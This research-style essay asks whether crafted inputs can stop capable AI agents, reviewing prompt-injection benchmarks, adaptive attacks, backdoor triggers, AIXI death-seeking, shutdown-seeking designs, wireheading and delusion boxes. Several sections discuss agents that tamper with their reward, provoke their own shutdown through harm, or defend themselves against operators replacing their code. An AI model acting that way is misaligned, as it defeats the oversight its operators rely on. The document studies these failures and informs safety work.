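# Can a crafted input reliably stop a capable AI agent?

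## What it means to stop an agent with an input

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions. A program that plays Go is an agent, and so is a large language model that books flights through a web browser. Since an agent's actions depend on what it observes, anyone who controls part of what it observes can influence what it does. Some safety researchers want to use this influence to stop a dangerous agent without access to the computers that run it. People who run ordinary agents don't want anyone to be able to stop theirs this way. A crafted input is an observation, message or situation designed to change what an agent does. Both groups need to know whether such an input can reliably stop a capable agent.

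### The agent loop, value and AIXI

Theoretical work on this question mostly uses the language of reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines a setup in which the agent takes an action at each time step and the environment returns a percept, made up of an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the full record of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that turns any history into the next action, and this formalism treats the agent and its policy as the same thing.

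To say that one policy is better than another we need a score. The value of a policy at time t is the reward it can expect from then on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

value = expected (γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …) / Γₜ

Here r is the reward at each step, γ is the discount (that step's weight), and Γₜ is the sum of the weights from t onwards, which keeps the value on the same scale as the rewards. If each weight is nine tenths of the one before, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. An agent that discounts steeply therefore loses very little, by its own score, from being stopped a thousand steps from now.

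An agent that knew exactly how its environment worked could simply pick the policy with the highest value. AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, covers the harder case where the agent does not know. It gives every environment that a computer program could generate a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes's rule as percepts arrive, and always takes the action with the highest weighted average value across the environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture of all the environments.

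An attacker who controls an agent's percepts can influence its beliefs, because the agent updates on those percepts as evidence. Suppose the agent still considers only two environments possible, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the next percept has probability 0.1 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.08 and 0.16, so the new weights are one third and two thirds, and a single percept has reversed which environment the agent considers more likely.

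Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute its weights. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes another difference between AIXI and real machines. AIXI sits outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed input and output channels, whereas a real agent is a physical part of the world it acts on and is smaller than that world. A theorem about AIXI may therefore not apply to a real system. But if an input can stop an agent that has unlimited computing power and draws the best possible conclusions from its data, then a lack of that kind of intelligence does not explain the failure.

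### Halting, neutralising and redirecting

Suppose a company uses an agent to reconcile its invoices, and somebody has planted text in one of them. The text halts the agent if it makes the agent stop acting on its task, for example by closing the job and reporting that it cannot go on. The text neutralises the agent if the agent keeps acting but makes no progress, as when it opens the same file over and over. The text redirects the agent if the agent still works effectively but for somebody else, as when it emails the invoices to a stranger.

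Most of the evidence about language-model agents (large language models that act through tools such as a browser or a command line) concerns redirecting them. The usual method is prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the agent reads while working. These results are relevant to halting because an attacker who could make an agent take any action they chose could make it take the action that ends the task. But a successful redirection shows only that the agent took one particular action, and some agents may respond differently to a request to stop.

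An operator's own switch differs from a crafted input because it works regardless of what the agent would have chosen. The operator can kill the process or revoke the agent's passwords. The halt order in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) is a switch of this kind, and it ends a job's output within 35 seconds according to the company's *Control Room* page. A crafted input becomes the latest entry in the agent's history, which the policy turns into an action as usual, and the attack fails if that action is to carry on.

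### Some defeating input almost always exists

In one sense the answer is yes, as the game of matching pennies shows. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first player is an agent with a deterministic policy, one that always gives the same action for the same history, and the second has the agent's code and enough computing power to run it. The second player can work out what the agent is about to choose and choose the opposite, winning every round however capable the agent is.

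*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts from a puzzle about two deterministic players who can each predict the other. In matching pennies, the second player picks tails in answer to heads, but the first player foresees this and picks tails too, so no consistent pair of choices exists. If each program tries to predict the other by simulating it, the simulations never end. The paper resolves this with an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, and answers at random where a definite answer would contradict itself. Agents with access to the device play the equilibrium of the game, which in matching pennies means each picks heads half the time. So an attacker with no advantage in prediction gets no advantage in the game. The result requires both sides to share the same device, an assumption that a later paper in the same line, *Limit-Computable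 Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), describes as hard to justify for players in the real world.

Legg (2006) proves a more general version of the one-sided case in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*. For any computable program that predicts the next symbol in a string of zeros and ones, there is a sequence that it predicts wrongly at every step. The first symbol is the opposite of what the program predicts from the empty string, and each later symbol is the opposite of what it predicts from the symbols so far. This sequence is barely more complex than the predictor, since generating it only requires adding a step that flips the predictor's answer. A more sophisticated predictor is not defeated by that sequence, but it is defeated by another one built from its own code in the same way.

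An agent can defend itself by randomising, but only to a limited extent. If it picks heads or tails with a fair coin, any opponent wins only half the rounds on average, however well the opponent knows its code, because the code does not contain the outcome of the toss. Legg finds that a randomising predictor likewise does no better than about half against an adversary who can estimate its probabilities. With ten options instead of two, an agent that has to match its opponent can guarantee itself only one win in ten.

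Current language models are poor at making unpredictable choices. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play versions of matching pennies. In the symmetric version, Gemma 4 31B reasoned before answering but had no source of random numbers, and as the matching player it picked whichever option the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) did so in 348 to 355 of 360 replies. An opponent who knew the order of the list would have won nearly every round without seeing any code. In a separate task, Foster told the models to choose evenly and showed them their own earlier choices. Five of the six got close to fifty-fifty, but by switching in 80 to 99% of consecutive decisions, which is about as easy to exploit. A random-number tool helped a great deal, but in the game an informed opponent could still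 earn roughly 4 to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the models, partly because some of them often didn't use the tool. Against Haiku and Luna, the gain was not distinguishable from zero.

An even simpler argument shows that halting inputs exist. Any agent that stops when its task is complete must stop after some histories, and each of those histories is trivially an input that halts it.

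Neither argument helps a real attacker much. The matching-pennies opponent must know the agent in detail, compute its move before the agent makes it, and control what decides who wins. Even then, it wins only that round, and the agent can still play the next one. A real attacker may be able to change only one of the hundreds of web pages that an agent reads. The debate should therefore focus on the open questions of whether an attacker can find a defeating input, get it to the agent, and rely on it to work, rather than on whether such an input exists.

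### What "reliably" has to mean

Delivery is whether the crafted input reaches the agent. The agent may never open the page, or a filter may strip the text out first. Compliance is whether the agent halts once it has read the input. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) holds delivery fixed in its benchmark, KILLBENCH, and measures only compliance. The success rate of an actual attack is the product of the two rates, so an input that reaches half of its targets and halts 90% of those it reaches will stop 45% of its targets.

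An input is selective if it stops the intended agents and leaves others working. A vandal doesn't need selectivity, but it is essential for stopping one rogue agent on a shopping site while thousands of legitimate agents place orders there.

Transfer means that an input that works on one agent also works on another. It matters most to an attacker who has to practise on a different model from the one they want to stop. The evidence all comes from attacks that redirect agents rather than stop them, and in it, attacks that beat stronger models transferred better than attacks that beat weaker ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), an analysis of a large public competition, found that the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3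 VL 235B worked on Opus. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports the same pattern, with average transfer of 82.5% for attacks that worked on GPT-5 and 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

*APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark in which attackers try to get payments past an AI agent, is a partial counterexample. At its Levels 2 to 4, 83 of 2,809 replayed attacks beat at least one of fourteen models. More than half of those 83 beat exactly one, and none beat more than five. The difference is probably due partly to how success is defined. *APort Vault* counts only payments that went through without permission, and notes that attacks which merely got a model to request such a payment transferred far more readily. The pattern in the other two studies is still a problem for anyone who hopes to stop the most robust agent in existence, because attacks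 transfer well from more robust models to weaker ones, and there is no more robust model on which to develop an attack against that agent.

The last requirement is that the input must keep working after others adapt to it. Once a crafted input has worked in public, developers can train agents against it, operators can filter it out, and an agent that learns may start to avoid whatever delivered it. An input that works only once may be enough in an emergency, but it is hard to call reliable.

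### What the attacker knows

How hard it is to find such an input depends on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker who has the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run private copies and calculate how each small change to the input affects the agent's output. Such an attacker is the closest practical equivalent to the matching-pennies opponent, but if the agent samples its actions at random, the attacker can calculate only the probability of each action.

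An attacker with query access can only submit inputs and watch what happens, but that is still considerable access. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used sixteen agents to attack each target. The attackers shared notes on what had worked and had up to 320 tries per scenario. They tried to make the target call an unrelated, harmless tool, a goal chosen so that a model's knowledge of what is dangerous would not help it much. A request to stop is arguably closer to this than to theft. Small leaks of information helped the attackers. When one of the weaker attacking models could read the target's reasoning as well as its actions, the share of scenarios in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 tries fell from 73% to 61%.

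The attacker may instead know the secret trigger for a backdoor, which is a hidden response placed in a model during training. Whoever planted the backdoor doesn't need to search for an input later. The hard part for them was getting access to the training.

### The arithmetic of repetition

Whether an input is reliable enough depends on whether the attacker needs it to work once or every time. Suppose it works with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so an input that works just 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of working at least once in a hundred tries. The chance that it works every time is pⁿ, so an input that stops each copy of an agent with 95% probability has about a 36% chance of stopping all of 20 copies. That chance rises to about 82% if p is 99%, and to about 98% if p is 99.9%.

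A nuisance attacker who only wants to stop any one agent can use an input that usually fails. Someone trying to shut down a dangerous agent that runs in many copies needs an input that works almost every time, especially if a surviving copy can restart the rest.

Independence is a strong assumption, and when it fails, the estimated chance of success can be too low or too high. Copies of one model tend to do the same thing in the same situation, as in Foster's experiment, which recorded 1,440 identical choices. If the missing 5% consists of particular tasks on which the input never works, then 20 copies on one shared task will either all stop or all continue, and the chance of halting them all goes back up to 95%. Likewise, sending the same text a hundred times to an agent that always ignores it is no more likely to stop it than sending it once.

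An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts. The most robust target that Kurakin and colleagues tested, Gemini 4 Argon with Google's outer layers of defence switched off, resisted attack in 87% of scenarios after 150 tries. If every try had the same small chance of success, it should have resisted in about 74% of scenarios after all 320 tries, but it did so in only 66%. With only a hundred scenarios, the gap could be partly luck, but later tries being better than earlier ones would also produce a gap in this direction.

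## Agents that prefer to end themselves

The easiest agent to stop would be one that already preferred to stop, because an outsider would only have to show it how, not trick it. Most goals give an agent a reason to keep running, since it can do nothing more towards them once it has stopped. But Martin and colleagues found that for ideal agents like AIXI, the preference to keep running depends on whether the designer wrote the rewards as positive or negative numbers.

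### Measure loss and the death state

After each action, AIXI gives a probability to every percept that might come next. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output partway through. AIXI can't leave those programs out, since no algorithm can tell in general which ones they are.

The shortfall is the measure loss. For an environment ν, a history h and an action a, it is

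L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

where the sum runs over every possible percept e. If an environment produces one percept with probability 0.6, another with probability 0.3 and no others, the measure loss is 0.1. Martin and colleagues read this as a 10% chance that the agent dies. The agent needs a new percept before it can choose again, so if the next one never arrives, it never acts again.

Another way to model death is as a state that the agent cannot leave, where it receives the same percept forever whatever it does. The paper proves that the two models are equivalent for an agent that maximises value, provided the death state has a reward of 0. The proof takes an environment with measure loss and constructs a second one that assigns the missing probability to a new "death percept", which has a reward of 0 and repeats forever. If 10% of the probability is missing, that 10% adds nothing to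 a policy's value in the original environment, because there is no reward to count, and nothing in the second, because every reward after death is 0. Each policy therefore has the same value in both environments, and the agent behaves as if death had a reward of exactly 0, although nobody specified that reward.

### The sign of the rewards

Suppose the agent knows how its environment works, and one of its available actions leads to certain death. That action is worth 0. If rewards are never negative and another action offers some chance of a positive reward, that action is worth more than 0, so the agent avoids death. If all rewards are negative, every way of staying alive is worth less than 0, so the agent takes the fatal action immediately.

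Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.6 for each step it stays alive, for ten steps, with no discounting. Living is worth 6 and dying is worth 0, so the agent chooses to live. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes living worth −0.4 a step, or −4 in total. Dying is still worth 0, so the agent now chooses to die, although only the rewards have changed.

Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's behaviour, because it lowers the value of every policy equally. Here the subtraction doesn't affect the steps after death, because they have no explicit reward. If the designer adds the death state to the environment and subtracts 1 from its reward too, dying is worth −10 and living is worth −4, so the agent again chooses to live.

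The effect also appears when death is only a risk. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment where one action always pays 1 and another has an equal chance of paying 2 or ending the interaction. Rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, playing safe is worth −2 and taking the risk is worth −1/3, so the agent takes the risk.

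Wyeth and Hutter also question whether measure loss has much to do with death, and know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of dying. The missing probability could equally mean that a hypothesis has stopped making predictions, so the agent doesn't know what comes next. They examine an agent that responds to this ignorance by assuming the worst. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst future is a string of zeros, and the agent acts just as it would if the missing probability meant death. But if rewards run from −1 to 0, the worst future gives a reward of −1 at every step. In the ten-step example, the supposedly fatal action would then be worth −10, and the agent would choose to live. Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, so neither reading is clearly right. Hutter invented AIXI and co-wrote the original paper, so the doubt deserves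 some weight. The death-seeking result depends on both the sign of the rewards and how the designer treats the missing probability.

### Trained agents that end their episodes early

A version of this problem also occurs in practical reinforcement learning. Agents often train in episodes, which end when, for example, a simulated robot falls over or reaches its target. The final state is called absorbing because the agent can't leave it, and many training programs implicitly give that state a reward of 0.

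*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examines how reward formulas can lead agents that learn by imitating an expert to end episodes early. A discriminator network estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the agent's reward rises with D. One common reward formula, log(D), is never positive, so extra steps can't raise the agent's total reward and it has a reason to end the episode. A different formula can produce rewards of either sign, but they tend to be negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell the agent's actions from the expert's. Agents trained this way commonly finished an episode early to avoid further penalties instead of learning to imitate the expert.

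The opposite failure comes from a third formula, −log(1 − D), which is never negative and so rewards the agent for every extra step. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate it with a small environment of two ordinary states and a goal. With their numbers, going straight to the goal scores about 0.77, while taking one needless step back first scores about 1.06. The agent stays active, but its reward leads it to put off finishing. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this survival bias.

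The sign of the reward can raise an agent's score even when the agent learns nothing from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues showed this with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that does well by staying upright. They replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that output 0.5 for every input, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and had nothing to imitate. It still reached about a third of the expert's score.

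The proposed remedy is to learn a reward for the absorbing state too, so that ending an episode can be worth more or less than 0, depending on what the expert did. This serves the same purpose as giving AIXI an explicit reward for death. On tasks where a simulated robot arm had to move quickly to a block or push one block against another, agents with the remedy learned quickly, while agents with the always-positive reward and no remedy failed completely, despite 600 human demonstrations.

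This is good evidence that the sign of the reward matters for trained agents as well as for the ideal agents of theory. It is weaker evidence that an attacker could use this to stop an agent, because the agents that quit early learned to do so over many episodes of training. Someone who encounters an agent after training can't change the reward formula it was trained on.

### Why a survivor stops expecting to die

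AIXI does not initially know how dangerous its environment is, so it has to use experience to estimate its chance of dying. Martin and colleagues prove that this estimate eventually falls to zero along the course the agent actually takes, even if the danger is real.

A risky world has a safe twin that redistributes the probability of death among the possible percepts. Each time the agent survives a risky step, its belief shifts towards the safe twin, which gave survival a higher probability. Only the agent's death could count as evidence for the risky world, and the agent cannot learn from its own death. Suppose the agent starts with even odds between the two worlds, and the risky one carries a 10% chance of death at each step. The probability of surviving 20 steps is 1 in the safe world and 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, in the risky one. After surviving 20 steps, the agent's belief in the risky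 world has fallen from 50% to 0.12/1.12, or about 11%.

A long-running agent has a lot of evidence that its usual routine is safe, so it has reason to doubt an outsider who warns that the routine is about to kill it. A sufficiently specific warning might still be some evidence of danger.

An agent may never correct a false belief about an action it hasn't tried. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that can either stay where it is or jump off a cliff. If its rewards are positive and it thinks the jump is fatal, it never jumps. While it stays put, it receives the same percepts whether the cliff is deadly or harmless, so its belief never changes and it would avoid even a harmless cliff forever. If an attacker could give an agent this kind of belief about its task, experience would never correct it.

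### A prior that holds an agent to one course

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how far an untested belief can constrain an agent. Rewards in their setting range from 0 to 1. For any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, they describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. They call this punishment "hell". They then construct a prior (a set of starting weights) that puts most of its weight on this environment and a small share, just under some number ε, on AIXI's usual mixture of environments.

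An agent that departs from the policy gets no reward if the punishment is real, and at most 1 if it isn't. Since the agent gives a weight below ε to the possibility that the punishment isn't real, its expected reward from departing is less than ε. It therefore sticks to the policy for as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. If ε is 0.01, an agent that expects 0.02 from doing nothing will keep doing nothing, even if working would in fact earn it close to 1.

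As long as the agent follows the policy, experience doesn't weaken its belief that departing from it would be punished. Until the agent departs, the punishing environment gives every percept the same probability as the usual mixture does, so updating by Bayes's rule doesn't change the weights. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In one of their examples, an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, but its prior makes it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right. Its average reward is one third per bit, while tossing a coin would average one half. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, extends the theorem to more classes of environments.

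Some agents avoid this trap. An agent that cares only about the very next reward does well at the prediction task, because it gives permanent punishment no more weight than punishment that lasts one step. Bayesian agents also learn to do well in a class of environments where they can always recover from a mistake, provided they look further and further ahead. The general remedy is extra exploration, which means trying actions that look bad to check whether they are. Leike and Hutter point out that the known method sometimes requires the agent to take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent that tests every warning is hard to trap with a false one, but it will also be harmed by ignoring some that are true.

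### Making an agent seek its own shutdown

Some researchers would like to deliberately build a wish for shutdown into powerful agents. Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, a mechanism that shuts an agent down when it becomes dangerous. An agent that wanted to die would end itself once it was competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. This tripwire has no rule for a clever agent to get round, whereas other tripwires need someone to specify a forbidden act and detect it. However, an agent that only wants to stop existing has no reason to care what else it destroys. Martin and colleagues concede that a suicidal agent would be a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

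In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) develop the idea into a fuller proposal. The agent's only final goal is to be shut down, and its environment prevents this until it develops a dangerous ability. If the designers fear hacking, for example, they can lock the off-button in a safe that opens with a cryptographic code, and offer access to the safe in exchange for completed work. An agent that can't break the code works to earn access, while one that can break it opens the safe and shuts itself down instead of using its new skill on anyone else.

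The main objection, that such an agent may try to get itself shut down, predates the proposal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) addresses the shutdown problem, which is how to build an agent that neither resists its off-button nor tries to get it pressed. It proves that if being shut down scores highly enough, the agent will sacrifice some of its score from normal work to make its programmers press the button. Suppose the agent expects a score of 10 from its normal work and 50 from being shut down, and the programmers have a 1% chance of pressing the button. Its expected score is 10.4. If it does something alarming that lowers its work score by 1 and raises the chance of a press to 50%, its expected score rises to 29.5. The paper warns that such an agent might do deliberate harm to convince people to turn it off.

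Goldstein and Robinson accept that the agent might try to annoy or frighten people into shutting it down, but they regard this as a flaw in its surroundings that designers can fix. If an agent that is supposed to draw cute animals starts producing disturbing images, its owners turn it off and change the incentives for the next version. They might answer misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, which cuts the agent's computing power until it can barely run, so that misbehaving is a worse route to its goal than doing the work. This reply is convincing for disturbing images but much less so if the agent's first threat is serious, because the owners then have to weaken the agent before it can act, and they may not get the chance to build an improved version.

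Training might also produce a goal slightly different from the one intended. Goldstein and Robinson note that an agent rewarded for pressing a shutdown button may come to care about the button itself, and disconnect it so that pressing it doesn't turn the agent off. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related failure, in which an agent comes to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake and stays on to keep taking them.

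*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a more recent version, in which the agent has useful work as a second goal, to pursue if it can't shut itself down. The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes (closed computing environments). The inner one is only just strong enough that an escape would be worrying. A simple off-button sits between it and the outer sandbox, which is as hard to break out of as possible. One suggested mechanism is a public website that triggers the shutdown if it gets even one visit, so an agent that gained free access to the web could stop itself at once.

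Conitzer acknowledges that a model whose earlier training taught it to complete every goal might delay its shutdown until it had finished the work, possibly making major changes in the world along the way. People might also come to depend on the agent for years before it found a way out of the inner sandbox. Conitzer sketches a proof that the scheme is safe under four strong assumptions: every dangerous ability comes with an easier way out of the inner sandbox, developers test an agent that can escape before they build a dangerous one, that agent presses the button, and the developers then stop building stronger systems. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI agents, objects that "no engineer can supply" the last assumption.

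### What an outsider could exploit

In almost all of these results, the reason to stop comes from the reward scale, the prior or the goal, which the designer sets and ordinary observations don't change.

A possible exception is that percepts include rewards, so an attacker who controlled the whole percept could punish the agent at every step. If rewards range from 0 to 1, no sequence of percepts can make dying strictly better than living, because death is worth 0 and every future is worth at least 0. If rewards can be negative, the attacker could keep giving rewards of −1 until the agent expected nothing better from any course of action. Death, worth 0, would then look attractive, but the agent would also have to know of an action that ends it. This attack requires far more control than planting text on a web page, and a deployed language-model agent usually receives no reward while it works,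 since its rewards were used in training.

A threat requires less access. Suppose an agent with rewards from 0 to 1 reads a message warning that it will never receive any reward again if it continues its task. Continuing is worth 0.8 if the threat is empty and 0 if it is real, while sitting idle is worth 0.2 either way. If the agent believes the threat with probability q, continuing is worth 0.8 × (1 − q), so the agent sits idle only if q is above 75%. An agent with a sensible prior will rarely believe a stranger's message that strongly. If it does, it may never find out that the threat was empty, for the same reason that it never learns about the cliff. Even then, the threat would only neutralise the agent and couldn't make it prefer to end itself, because the threatened punishment is no worse than death.

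Agents designed to seek shutdown are the most exposed to outsiders, because anyone who gives such an agent the means to shut down has stopped it. Giving the agent the code to Goldstein and Robinson's safe would halt it without any deception. Anyone who found the address of Conitzer's website could presumably trigger the shutdown by visiting it, unless the site checked who its visitors were. Such an input might also work on many agents at once. Conitzer notes that if an agent escapes because of a widely publicised discovery, earlier and less capable versions may be able to use the same discovery to shut themselves down. An operator who relied on these agents would have to keep the shutdown method secret from customers, competitors and vandals, because a vandal who learned it could stop the agents while they were still harmless and doing useful work.

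## Agents that delude themselves or get stuck on a signal

An agent with no wish to die can still abandon its task if it finds an easier way to score well. An agent that learns from rewards can do this by taking control of the signal that gives it its score, which researchers call wireheading. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) traces the idea to a 1954 experiment in which a rat pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of its own brain. Wireheading neutralises an agent but doesn't halt it, since the agent keeps acting.

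### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies wireheading with an imaginary device called a delusion box. Every observation passes through the box before reaching the agent. At first the box leaves observations unchanged, but at each step the agent chooses both an ordinary action and a program for the box to run on the next observation. The box represents any shortcut an agent might find in the real world, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its rewards.

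The paper compares four ideal agents that resemble AIXI and differ mainly in what they count as success. The reward-seeker, whose rewards range from 0 to 1, programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. It leaves the rest of each observation unchanged, so it can still see the world and reason about it.

A goal-seeker scores once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal. It prefers to score sooner, so it programs the box to display the shortest series of observations that would count as success. A prediction-seeker scores whenever it correctly guesses its next observation, so it programs the box to display a simple pattern. Both agents have to replace what they see, which blinds them to the real world.

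A knowledge-seeker scores by ruling out hypotheses about its environment. It has no lasting use for the box, because it can't learn anything from observations it wrote itself. Orseau explained in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that an agent can easily fake a reward but already knows whatever it would put into a fake discovery.

### How sure the agent has to be

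An agent may not know whether a delusion box exists. Let P be the probability that the reward-seeker gives to the box, and let r be the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P × 1, since the agent gets a reward of 1 if the box exists and can't get less than 0 if it doesn't. Working normally is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes that the agent would earn a perfect reward in any world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once

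P > P × r + (1 − P), which rearranges to P > 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the agent uses the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. If r is 0.9, it has to be about 91% sure, so an agent that is doing badly at its task is easier to divert.

These figures are upper limits, and the agent may switch earlier. If normal work earns 0.5 a step whether or not there is a box, the agent prefers the box as soon as it is more than 50% sure. It can also test the box for one step and go back to work if nothing happens. Suppose it cares equally about the next 100 rewards. The agent loses 0.5 if the test fails and gains 0.5 at each of the 100 steps if it succeeds, so testing is worthwhile even if it is just 1% sure.

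Even without a test, the goal-seeker needs little confidence to use the box, because its score halves with each step of delay. If honest work takes ten steps and faking success takes three, it uses the box once its confidence P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or about 0.8%.

To neutralise a reward-seeker this way, an outsider would have to supply a box that works, since a false rumour of one might delay the agent by only one step. The goal-seeker is more vulnerable because its score depends entirely on what it observes. An outsider who controls its observations can show it a false success, after which it has nothing left to work for. A goal-seeking invoice agent would stop if a forged message convinced it that the accounts already balanced.

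### The simpleton gambit

A companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), considers an offer that an agent can't test first. In the human version, a scientist you trust completely promises to make you happy forever with an operation that will leave you as intelligent as a stone. In the agent's version, the agent is offered whatever it values if it replaces its own program with one that takes the same action forever. The paper calls this the simpleton gambit. The environment can read the agent's code, so it can tell whether the agent has accepted and provide what was promised only if it has.

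The reward-seeker accepts the offer once it believes the offer is genuine with probability greater than 1 / (2 − r), by the same calculation as for the delusion box. The goal-seeker also accepts for some goals, because if it tries everything else and fails, the most probable remaining worlds are those in which only the sacrifice works.

The knowledge-seeker resisted the box, but it too accepts the deal if it comes to believe that its observations will stay simple for as long as it stays intelligent and will become endlessly complex once it is a simpleton. Orseau and Ring couldn't determine whether the prediction-seeker accepts the deal, which it doesn't need in order to learn to predict well. Only an agent whose sole aim is to keep its code unchanged is certain to refuse, because accepting would change its code.

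The gambit is more useful to an attacker than the box because a false offer does as much damage as a true one. An agent that accepts a false offer may get no reward and can't undo its decision. Orseau and Ring argue that no reward-seeking agent can choose correctly in every environment, since one that always refuses misses out when the offer is genuine. But the agent first has to believe the offer, and they assume it has become confident enough. An agent that earns a reward of 0.9 per step would have to be about 90% sure that a stranger's promise of maximum reward was true.

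*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) finds that self-modification is harmless only if the agent foresees its effects and judges the future by its current utility function, the rule that scores outcomes for it. These conditions keep an agent from swapping its goal for an easier one. They don't protect a reward-seeker from the gambit, because the agent's current utility is its reward, which is what the gambit offers.

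### A deluded agent may still defend itself

Ring and Orseau give a strong reason to doubt that a wireheading agent would be harmless, and so that someone could deal with a dangerous agent by giving it a delusion box. They let the environment rewrite the agent's code, and consider a simple case in which the code is either the original program or a "simpleton" program that makes the box report a reward of 0 forever.

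A reward-seeker that knows its environment will set the box to report 1, so it gets a reward of 1 at every step while its code is intact and 0 after someone replaces it. A survival agent also scores 1 while its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise. The two agents get the same score in every situation, so they behave the same way. The task the designers wanted the reward-seeker to do no longer affects its behaviour.

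This agent loses no reward by defending itself. The box keeps giving it a reward of 1 while it uses its ordinary actions to deal with threats, and because it has altered only its reward, it can still see an operator coming to switch it off. Suppose it cares about the next 1,000 rewards and thinks there is a 10% chance that the operator is about to replace its code. That threat lowers its expected reward by 100, so it has good reason to remove the threat.

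A goal-seeker may first look for a safe state in which to use the box, which Ring and Orseau suggest it could reach by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. A prediction-seeker has to choose between watching for danger, which means making some wrong predictions, and staying blind to it. A knowledge-seeker also needs to survive, but it gains nothing from survival alone, so it doesn't turn into a survival agent.

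The exact equivalence holds only in one special case, for an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect learning agents to come to behave similarly, but they present their results as arguments, not full proofs. A delusion box also looks like a poor way to contain a dangerous agent. It would stop the agent from pursuing its original goal, but could give it a new reason to fight anyone who tried to turn it off.

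Threats can still influence a survival agent. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. After enough deletions, the agent never takes that action again, even if the punishment has stopped. However, an outsider who could delete the program for one step could presumably delete it permanently.

### Why rewards invite tampering

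The delusion box argument assumes that the agent cares about the reward signal itself. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that no amount of observation can guarantee that the agent will instead learn what the signal stands for.

Suppose people reward a cleaning robot whenever they see that a room is clean. The robot could conclude that its goal is a clean room or that its goal is to receive the reward signal. Both explanations fit everything it has seen, because the signal has always followed the clean room. The robot can find out which is right only by sending itself the signal while the room is dirty. If it does, it receives a high reward, which fits only the second explanation. Cohen and colleagues conclude that this gives an advanced agent a reason to take control of how its reward is provided. They also raise concerns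 about each of several proposed remedies, including agents that imitate people and agents that care only about the near future.

Hibbard proposes defining an agent's goal in terms of its model of the world rather than its observations. Hibbard's own example is methamphetamine. Someone who predicts, from their model of the world, that addiction would make them stop caring about their health and family has a reason not to start, however pleasant the drug would be. Similarly, an agent that wants a clean room would predict that the delusion box would leave the room dirty, so it would have no reason to use the box.

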